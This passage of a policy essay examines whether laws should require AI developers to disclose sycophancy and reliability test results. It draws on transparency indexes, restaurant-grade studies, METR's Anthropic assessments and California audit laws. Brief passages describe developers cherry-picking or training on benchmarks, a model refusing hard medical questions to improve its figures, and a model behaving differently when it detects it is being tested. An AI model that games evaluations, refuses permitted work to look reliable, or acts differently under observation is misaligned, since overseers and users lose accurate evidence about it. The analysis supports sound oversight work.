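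A company's reputation can also encourage quality. Jin and Leslie (2009) found in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's name. Hygiene still improved significantly after grade cards arrived, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be "a poor substitute for full information". A small company that sells a companion chatbot built on a famous developer's model is in a similar position to a franchised branch.

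### What developers disclose when asked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of voluntary disclosure by AI developers. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses specific facts about how it builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, and the companies could contest the results.

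The 2025 edition, published that December, appears to be the latest. Its average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Fifty-five of the questions were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers deliberately made some of them harder. They also added companies that scored badly. But seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, and some stopped disclosing information they had previously given. OpenAI, for example, named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

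The findings on evaluations are the most relevant to advice.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published with the model | 4 |
| The code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
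| Whether its precautions work | 3 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap between 12 and 4 exists because good ability scores help to sell a model, while published risks may help someone to sue. The attorneys general showed that the worry about lawsuits is reasonable when they used OpenAI's and Anthropic's own publications against the industry.

The index also suggests that customers who ask for information tend to get it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about them. The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If unravelling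 were happening, the best of them would try harder to stand out.

The index does not specifically measure openness about sycophancy. For example, a company can lose points for not disclosing how much water it used in training. The second premise would be false if it meant that developers disclose nothing, because three had voluntarily published sycophancy figures by the end of 2025. The premise is much more convincing as a claim that developers will not keep publishing comparable figures, including bad ones. The EU's experience also supports this claim, since some developers published overdue training summaries only weeks before the AI Office could fine them.

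### Restaurant grades and hospital admissions

The best-known evidence that people act on the kind of information a disclosure law might produce comes from Los Angeles County's restaurant grade cards. A television report with hidden cameras in restaurant kitchens led the county to adopt the cards within a month. Jin and Leslie found that before the cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5% more than it would have with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

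Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the 20% finding in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). The researchers had been planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and could not understand why the Los Angeles result was so clear. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grades were introduced.

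Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which was recovering from a milder outbreak. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, and found nearly identical "effects". When they corrected the statistical model or used a better comparison group, the effect disappeared.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. The fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though not significant compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its kitchens at once, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation. However, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted in an earlier version of the critique that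 the better methods are too weak to detect even quite large effects. The grades may have prevented some illness, but nobody has shown that they did.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, but their critique makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors become more generous once a grade can hurt a business, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital data to argue for the first explanation. There is still fairly good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade in a window, but weaker evidence that the response made them safer.

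### Surgeons, advisers and readers

Ho and colleagues summarize research showing that disclosure has had mixed results in other fields. Report cards on nursing homes led patients to choose better-rated ones, but the effect was "minimal". David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that report cards on heart surgery had made society worse off because of which patients hospitals chose to treat. A hospital can lower its death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients. Similarly, an AI developer could improve its reliability figures by making its model refuse difficult medical questions, which may be the ones people most need answered.

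Disclosure can also change an adviser's behaviour. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose their conflict of interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A developer might likewise feel less pressure to fix a fault after disclosing it.

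Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, conclude from such cases that mandated disclosure is a "spectacular failure". For it to work, legislators must pick the right information, companies must present it honestly and clearly, and people must notice it, read it, understand it and change their decision. The law fails if any one of these steps does not happen. Legislators like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, so they keep adding more, and each new notice leaves people with less attention for the others. The woman with the medication, for example, is frightened and it is late, so she will not open a system card to look up a flip rate before asking her question.

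Part of the answer is to put the information where people make their decisions. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants, found that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one became less likely to receive another. A chatbot could show its results in the chat window, though a single number would hide a great deal. Phillip Leslie himself warned in an article from Stanford GSB (2005) that one grade for a health plan would not mean the same to all patients, because they want different things from it. People also want different things from a chatbot, and some want support.

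Disclosure can work even if consumers don't read the results, as long as somebody does. In *Fudging the nudge*, Ho criticises how restaurant grading works in practice but argues for publishing detailed inspection data, because intermediaries can analyse it and explain it to consumers. AI already has such intermediaries. The AI Accountability Lab grades training summaries, Artificial Analysis publishes guessing rates, and journalists report on both. A hospital's purchasing committee can reject a model on behalf of thousands of patients who don't know what calibration is, and regulators can compare a company's figures with its advertising.

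These readers need detailed results, but current laws often require only a "high-level" summary. They may also use published sycophancy rates to seek out sycophantic models. A company that sells virtual girlfriends, for example, could choose the most flattering model on the market because its customers would enjoy it. The fourth premise is therefore stronger for reliability than for sycophancy, since almost no buyer wants a model that invents drug doses.

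### The market case and the consumer-protection case

People with very different politics support disclosure, and they expect different readers to act on what developers disclose. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, makes the case for disclosure in *AI Transparency*. It is concerned mainly with left-wing bias in AI models and with harm to children. It says that government should not dictate where companies "set the ideological dial", but it wants Congress to require them to disclose where they have set it.

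The institute's proposal covers all three kinds of evidence. The largest developers would publish a "system specification" containing their training objectives, the model's known limitations, and any changes in post-training that shape its answers. Frontier developers would also publish their evaluation methods and results, including those on sycophancy and reliability. As written, the proposal is closer to what the woman at home needs than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

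The institute expects disclosure to work through the market and the courts. Customers who dislike what they read can switch to another model, and child safety groups can explain the technical results to parents, much as film ratings explain a film's content. Plaintiffs can compare a company's precautions with those its competitors have disclosed, which gives every company a reason to improve before anyone sues. The institute's main example is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025. According to the lawsuit over his death, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and taken no further action. The public learned of this only through the litigation.

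The market is a weak remedy for sycophancy if customers like being flattered. The courts look more promising because a judge's ruling doesn't depend on whether customers like the product, and the institute itself says that the legal route "may matter even more". But courts act only after the harm, and a comparison with competitors helps a plaintiff only if some of them do better. If every model praises users who stop their medication, the defendant has met the standard of its industry.

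The attorneys general and the groups that wrote to the Senate in September make a consumer-protection case, which starts from a company's duty not to mislead or injure its customers. Its remedies include independent audits and binding standards as well as disclosure, and an official can act before any customer has switched products or sued. This case depends less on people reading the disclosures and more on a competent, well-funded regulator. The institute's proposal includes no audits, so its main safeguard against false results is an employee willing to report them. The proposal would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and perhaps pay them a share of any penalty.

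## Whether published results can be trusted and compared

A whistleblower can expose false figures, but a developer can also mislead people with accurate ones. It can publish only its best results, test a different version from the one it sells, train the model on the test, or change the test when results get worse. The third premise requires published results to be informative, which they are only if readers can detect these practices or a law can prevent them.

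### Publishing the best three of ten tests

Large developers have many results to choose from. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks. Most of these probably measured ability, but there are also many sycophancy tests, because researchers disagree about what sycophancy is. The choice of test can reverse a model's ranking.

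Suppose a developer runs ten equally good sycophancy tests. Across the tests, its model is sycophantic in 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18%, 20%, 24% and 28% of conversations.

| Results published | Average |
|---|---|
| Best three | 6% |
| All ten | 15% |
| Worst three | 24% |

A developer that publishes only its best three results from the ten tests reports a sycophancy rate less than half its true average, even though every published figure is correct. If a rival averages 12% on the same ten tests and publishes them all, its model looks twice as sycophantic although it is less so. A hostile critic could publish only the worst three.

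The size of the distortion depends on how much the results vary. If they follow a bell curve, then on average

$$\text{reported average} \approx \text{true average} - 1.07\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of results across tests. Some of this variation is luck. Suppose the model's true rate is 15% on every test, and each test has 100 conversations. Chance alone gives a $\sigma$ of about 3.6 percentage points, so the best three tests would average about 11%. With 1,000 conversations per test they would average about 14%. Larger tests remove most of the luck, but they don't remove real differences between tests. A model that resists pushback and praises every poem will still have good results to publish and bad ones to leave out.

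It is hard to say how often developers report results selectively, because unpublished results leave no public trace. Wan and colleagues found that far more companies published ability results than risk results. Selective reporting would produce this gap, but some companies may not have run any risk tests.

The best remedy is to make each developer publish the results of every sycophancy test it ran on the released model. Readers could then calculate their own averages. A developer might skip tests it expects to do badly on, so a legislature would probably also have to require a few specific tests.

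### Testing one version and releasing another

In April 2025 Meta advertised the high score of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, where visitors' votes had put it in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked around 32nd. Meta's announcement said the high score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but readers could not tell how much that mattered. Shivalika Singh and colleagues later counted 27 private versions that Meta had tried on the site before the release, which gave it many chances of a lucky score.

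The version a developer tests can also differ from the one it sells in less obvious ways. A developer might test the bare model but sell a product that remembers its users, which tends to be more sycophantic. It might also test at a high effort setting but serve most customers at a low one. In either case, the published result would be accurate only for a version that few people use.

A developer should state exactly which version of the model it tested, publish the system prompt, memory and effort settings it used, and repeat the test whenever it changes any of these. Outsiders can check the result cheaply by paying for the ordinary product and running a sample of the test on it. Even a test of the right version can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than it would with a real user.

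### Training toward a known test

Test questions can get into a model's training data by accident, because developers collect so much text from the web. A developer can also train its model deliberately on the type of question a test uses. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the effect with a simple model, in which a published score has three parts:

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

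Here $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is a systematic bias, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $B$ is the validity of the test. Training on the test can raise $\xi$, so the score improves more than the model does. Asking more questions of the same kind won't remove this bias, because the model has learned that kind of question.

Training on the test also lowers $B$, which depends on how well each question tells models apart:

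$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the leading models' ability, and $z$ measures from 0 to 1 how far developers or their models have already been exposed to the question. $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability match. A question with a $z$ of 0.8 has lost four-fifths of its power to distinguish between models. A question that is easy for every leading model has lost most of that power even if nobody has trained on it.

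The standard pushback test, which makes a single objection to a correct answer, has probably suffered from both problems. Some of the improvement Queen and Zou found must be real, but a model can learn to resist one objection without learning to resist the sustained pressure in Huang's test.

Esposito and Zhang note that researchers have documented contaminated results for GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models. Readers usually can't check for contamination, because none of the companies in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed the overlap between their training data and the test data.

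It is still reasonable for developers to train against sycophancy. OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy, which its users would want. But the improvement may not extend beyond the test, and the best way to find out is to use questions the developer has never seen.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that such questions will become more expensive, because only a few experts can write questions that are hard for the best models. That seems less of a problem for sycophancy, because a harder test mostly needs a more persistent user, and a language model can play that part cheaply. Medical and legal cases will still need a professional to decide what good advice would have been.

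### Changing the measure between versions

Changing the test can hide an increase in sycophancy. Suppose last year's model was sycophantic in 20% of conversations on the old test, and this year's model is sycophantic in 10% on a new one. The rate seems to have halved, but if last year's model would have scored 8% on the new test, the new model is more sycophantic. Running the new test on both models would show this.

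A developer can also change its reported result by analysing the same test differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's 2026 estimates of how fast Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR published the range, but a company that chose its method after seeing the results could have reported almost no change or nearly a tripling. In a sycophancy test, similar choices include whether to count noncommittal answers and whose judgement to use as the human baseline.

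### What Evaluation Cards ask for

All these remedies require developers to describe their tests in more detail than they do now. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common format in *Evaluation Cards*. They drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI, then interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about which information they needed. The resulting framework has five categories. The right-hand column gives examples of what each category might cover for a sycophancy test.

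| Category | For a sycophancy test |
|---|---|
| Design | Which behaviours count as sycophancy, and why |
| Before execution | How the grader scores answers; any overlap between the questions and the training data |
| Execution | Model version, settings and number of turns; differences between runs |
| Lifecycle | Who can get the data; whether anyone still maintains the test |
| Reporting and publication | Who ran the test; what someone else would need to repeat it |

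The cards don't require any of this. Reuel and colleagues call the format "permissive", and an evaluator may leave any field blank. They point out that earlier forms of this kind took a lot of work to fill in and that few people did so. Their software therefore fills in most of a card from existing databases. It also flags missing settings, calculates how complete the documentation is, identifies whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and compares scores from different sources. It can trace a headline score to the specific test behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

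Reuel and colleagues applied the software to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain much of that disagreement without any dishonesty, but readers can't check this if the settings are missing.

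A legislature could make a few of the format's fields compulsory, such as the version, the settings, the number of conversations and the grading method. But a developer could still publish only the best three of ten tests. The software builds its cards from published results, so the other seven would have no cards. Reuel and colleagues leave it to separate registration systems to handle commitments made before a test.

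### Registering tests in advance

To register a test, a developer would file a plan before running it, listing the model version, questions, settings and grading method. A public registry would date the plan and later show the result next to it, or show that no result had been submitted. In the ten-test example, readers would see ten plans and three results.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that published results are more trustworthy when researchers must register their main outcome in advance. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of those published later, when registration was required. Other things had changed too, including the treatments patients were already receiving, so registration may not account for the whole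 drop. But the drop is large enough to suggest that the earlier researchers had often chosen their outcomes after seeing the data.

A developer can run a sycophancy test in an afternoon, so it could run ten tests privately, register the three with the best results, and then run those again. Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because nobody can run a five-year trial in secret beforehand. A registry for AI tests would therefore need either an auditor who can inspect the developer's computing logs, or tests that the developer can't run on its own because someone else holds the questions.

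### Public questions and hidden ones

If a tester publishes its questions, anyone can repeat the test, spot unfair cases and correct the grading, but developers can also train on the questions. Keeping the questions hidden prevents this, but then everyone has to trust the tester, and a test with bad questions may produce bad results for years.

Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a test's questions makes it less valid over time, while publishing its procedure makes it more valid. They recommend protected pools of live questions, with open procedures and independent governance. They also want public funding, because a company that maintains a good benchmark receives only part of the benefit and will tend to spend too little on it.

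The holder of a sycophancy test could publish its definition of sycophancy, its instructions to the people who write the questions and grade the answers, the graders' error rate and sample questions. It could replace a third of the hidden questions each year and publish the ones it replaces, so that outsiders could check whether past results were fair. It could also test each model on public and hidden questions of the same kind. If a model is sycophantic on 5% of 500 public questions and 15% of 500 hidden ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has probably trained the model on the public questions.

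Keeping test questions hidden is difficult. To test a commercial model, the holder of the questions normally has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. A contract can forbid recording them, and the holder can use new questions for the most important tests.

Whoever holds the test problems also has to be independent of the developers being tested. In January 2025 Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, acknowledged that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, with a verbal agreement not to train on them. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, but people who had seen its record score on FrontierMath a month earlier had reason to want to know about the funding and access.

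### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's records can look for unpublished tests, confirm which version the developer tested and check the analysis. The public benefits only if the evaluator can report what it finds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 12 developers and found that none committed to letting outside evaluators publish without interference.

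The study scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These standards are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would score 54%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell whether a revision was sensible or simply weakened a commitment. The study measured written promises about catastrophic risks, so a company may behave better than its framework requires, and its practice on sycophancy may differ.

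METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much the terms of outside assessments can vary. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary of that assessment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

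Any audit of sycophancy results should include at least that last right. To decide how far to trust an audit's conclusion, readers need to know whether the auditor relied on hidden evidence and whether the company could veto the report.

METR's access also allowed it to find a misleading statement that outsiders could not have detected. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure "plausible". METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

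The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

In Anthropic's defence, the private report also described the central estimate as more likely to be too high than too low, and METR's own later estimates varied widely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that the company had voluntarily revealed so much, some of it alarming. METR could identify the understatement only because Anthropic had written a franker version and let METR read it, so a developer that wrote nothing down or gave outsiders no access would have avoided the criticism.

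A developer could likewise announce that its model flatters users in "fewer than 10%" of conversations when the rate is 9.8% and the margin of error is two percentage points. A disclosure law should therefore require the rate and its margin of error, rather than a statement that the rate meets some threshold.

### California's two audit laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, two laws about who may audit AI systems. Both concern audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. The table is based on the texts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

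| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | From 2029, only auditors on a state register | No limit, but the state will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" |
| To what standard | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Methods that each organisation proposes when it applies, under state criteria due by 2028 |
| What the state publishes | Auditors' registration details and procedures | The criteria for designation |
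| Does it require audits? | No | No |

An auditor can register under AB 1405 without any certifications, but must list any it has. It must also file its standard procedures, including the basis for any claims about their accuracy. The state will publish these procedures with trade secrets removed, so a customer could compare two auditors' methods before hiring one.

The rules on independence are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the audited company in the subject of the audit. They may not seek a job there while the audit is under way. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor who writes a lenient report can apply as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules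 instead.

An auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in evidence or access. These details would help readers, but the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

SB 813 is more ambitious than AB 1405. Before designating an organisation, the state must consider whether the organisation has enough technical expertise and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each organisation will send the state and the Legislature an annual report summarising its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence, but the report does not have to include audit findings.

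The bill was once much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later draft would have created a state commission to develop standards for auditors to apply. An early draft would also have rewarded developers for certification. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant in such a case, but not conclusive. That is probably better for users, since under the early draft a developer could have used a weak certificate to defeat a strong claim.

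BSA, a software industry association, welcomed the removal of the commission and its standards in August but still called a state framework "premature". Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws. BSA is right that many of these audits, including those for sycophancy, have no settled standard. But that is also a reason for the state to help develop one. The final law instead leaves California with working groups and criteria for choosing auditors.

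As things stand, neither law would do much to make published sycophancy results more trustworthy. AB 1405 might apply to the child safety audits under SB 1119, although it exempts some audits that earlier laws require. But no California law requires a developer to publish how often its model flatters adults, so an audit of that figure would not be needed to comply with state law. A developer could hire an unregistered firm to confirm its best three results, and AB 1405's independence rules would not apply.

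## Objections from secrecy, cost and free speech

Even if an auditor could vouch for every published figure, developers would have reasons not to publish. A figure might help a rival or an attacker, cost more to produce than a small company can afford, or become evidence in a lawsuit. These drawbacks bear on the fifth premise, that the benefits of a legal duty outweigh them. Separately, a US court can strike down a disclosure law under the First Amendment, however useful the law is.

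### What a rival could learn

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of what it knows could help "malicious actors" and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. xAI has gone further and sued over AB 2013, California's training data law. It argues that the law makes it disclose trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

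Trade secrets deserve some protection. A developer might spend a year learning how to reward candour without making its model cold, and would have less reason to do so if it had to disclose the method to competitors. But developers could publish most of the evidence that users need while revealing very little of the method.

| Information | What a rival or attacker gains | Who could reasonably see it |
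|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate, accuracy, rate of wrong guessing | Almost nothing, since anyone can estimate these by using the product | The public |
| The fact that training rewards good user ratings | A hint | The public |
| The weight of each reward, and the full instructions to raters | Much of the recipe | A regulator or auditor |
| The reward model itself | The recipe, and a way to search for inputs the model handles badly | An auditor, on the developer's own computers |
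| Questions in a hidden test | A chance to train on them | The holder of the test |

OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used user ratings as a reward signal in training, but it didn't say how heavily it weighted them. A rival could probably have built little from that disclosure. The weighting is more useful to a competitor, but it is also the information an investigator would most want after a failure like the one in April 2025, so a regulator should be able to see it in confidence.

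In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies need to know what others do about safety in enough detail to copy it. Private sharing between competitors is legally and socially awkward, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, was writing about the risk of losing control of AI. The argument also applies to flattery, because if one company finds a training method that reduces it, users of every chatbot gain when the others adopt the method. The company that found the method would lose an advantage by publishing it, which is a fair reason not to require that. But it could publish its sycophancy score without losing anything, and a good score might even win it customers.

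### The redactions in METR's assessment

The current dispute over what a developer may withhold concerns evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research. METR reports that the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

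Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, which Cotra thinks they should not have to do. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and it is harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction to protect intellectual property is unavoidable.

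The company's control over access adds to the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR took no money, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may still object less than it should.

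On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She called the missing material "highly commercially sensitive", but conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply the same day, under the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

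In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them because he thinks there would otherwise be no report. He also wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

Byrne's distinction between publication and confidential disclosure is sound, and Anthropic's letter did not address it. The company might fairly worry about leaks, since a committee of politicians is not set up to protect trade secrets. A regulator with secure offices and penalties for leaking would be a safer recipient.

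Most of Anthropic's reasoning for secrecy would not justify withholding sycophancy results. Knowing how often Claude flatters people would not help a rival build a better model any faster, and Anthropic has published such figures itself. A disclosure law could therefore let developers redact training records, on terms like those in SB 53, but not the results of required tests.

### What it would cost, and for whom

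Small developers have the strongest objection on cost, because much of the work is the same for a company of any size. A $200,000 audit would cost 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 10% for one that earns $2 million.

Official cost estimates predate ChatGPT and concern specialised systems, so they are only a rough guide here. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the rules for high-risk AI at about €6,000–7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. A supporting study done for the Commission estimated about €29,000 a year for a company that was not already doing any of the required work, including about €3,600 for providing information to users and about €10,700 for accuracy and robustness. These figures suggest that publishing results costs much less than doing the work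 behind them.

Even the testing need not be expensive. Suppose a sycophancy test has 1,000 conversations, each using 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that developers charge for) across the model, the simulated user and the grader. At $10 per million tokens, the test would cost $500. Writing good questions and checking the grader would cost far more, but if a public body did that once, every developer could use the result.

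Close inspection is the expensive part of these requirements. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, plus about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic can easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees can't. Regulators could reasonably require a standard test from any company whose chatbot has many users, and a full audit only from the largest companies.

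The thresholds in the frontier AI laws are poorly suited to these requirements. Training compute may be a fair guide to whether a model could help with a biological weapon, but even a weak model can tell users what they want to hear. Revenue indicates what a company can afford, but a threshold of $500 million leaves out most companies that specialise in companion chatbots, whose users may be among the loneliest. The number of users is a better measure for advice, because the harm grows with it. California already uses one in SB 942, a law on identifying AI-generated images, video and audio, which applies to systems with more than a million monthly users. Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, but few would turn customers away to avoid a test that costs $500.

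Open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, have a stronger objection. They can't see most of the conversations people have with their models, control the system prompts or withdraw a faulty version. Other people also modify the models, sometimes within hours. These developers therefore couldn't meet a duty to report how their models behave in use. But they can test the versions they release, and a company that builds a product on one of those versions can test the product. Pleias, a small French developer, earned top marks for its EU training summary, which shows that a small company can document its work well. A hobbyist who adjusts a model for a few friends should not have to file anything.

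States could multiply these costs by defining sycophancy differently, and New York's and California's laws on minors already use different wording. If ten states each required developers to publish results under a different definition, a developer could run all ten tests for a few thousand dollars, but readers would see ten sycophancy rates for one model. States could agree to accept the same test without waiting for Congress to override their laws.

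A legislature might also pick a measure that soon becomes useless, as the single-objection test of 2023 largely has. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for standard claims that an auditor could simply verify, and that publishing far more evidence is more urgent. Researchers disagree enough about sycophancy that the same caution applies. A statute could let an agency choose the test and have each choice lapse after two years unless the agency renews it. But rulemaking often takes a year or more, while developers update their models every month or two, so the agency would do better to set the procedure and let whoever holds the test replace the questions.

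### When a state may compel a company to speak

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A court first chooses among three main standards for how closely to examine the law, and this choice often decides the case.

The most lenient First Amendment test for compelled disclosure comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could make him disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

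*Central Hudson* (1980) sets a stricter standard for commercial speech. Under it, a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The strictest standard, strict scrutiny, usually applies when a law compels non-commercial speech on a particular subject. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

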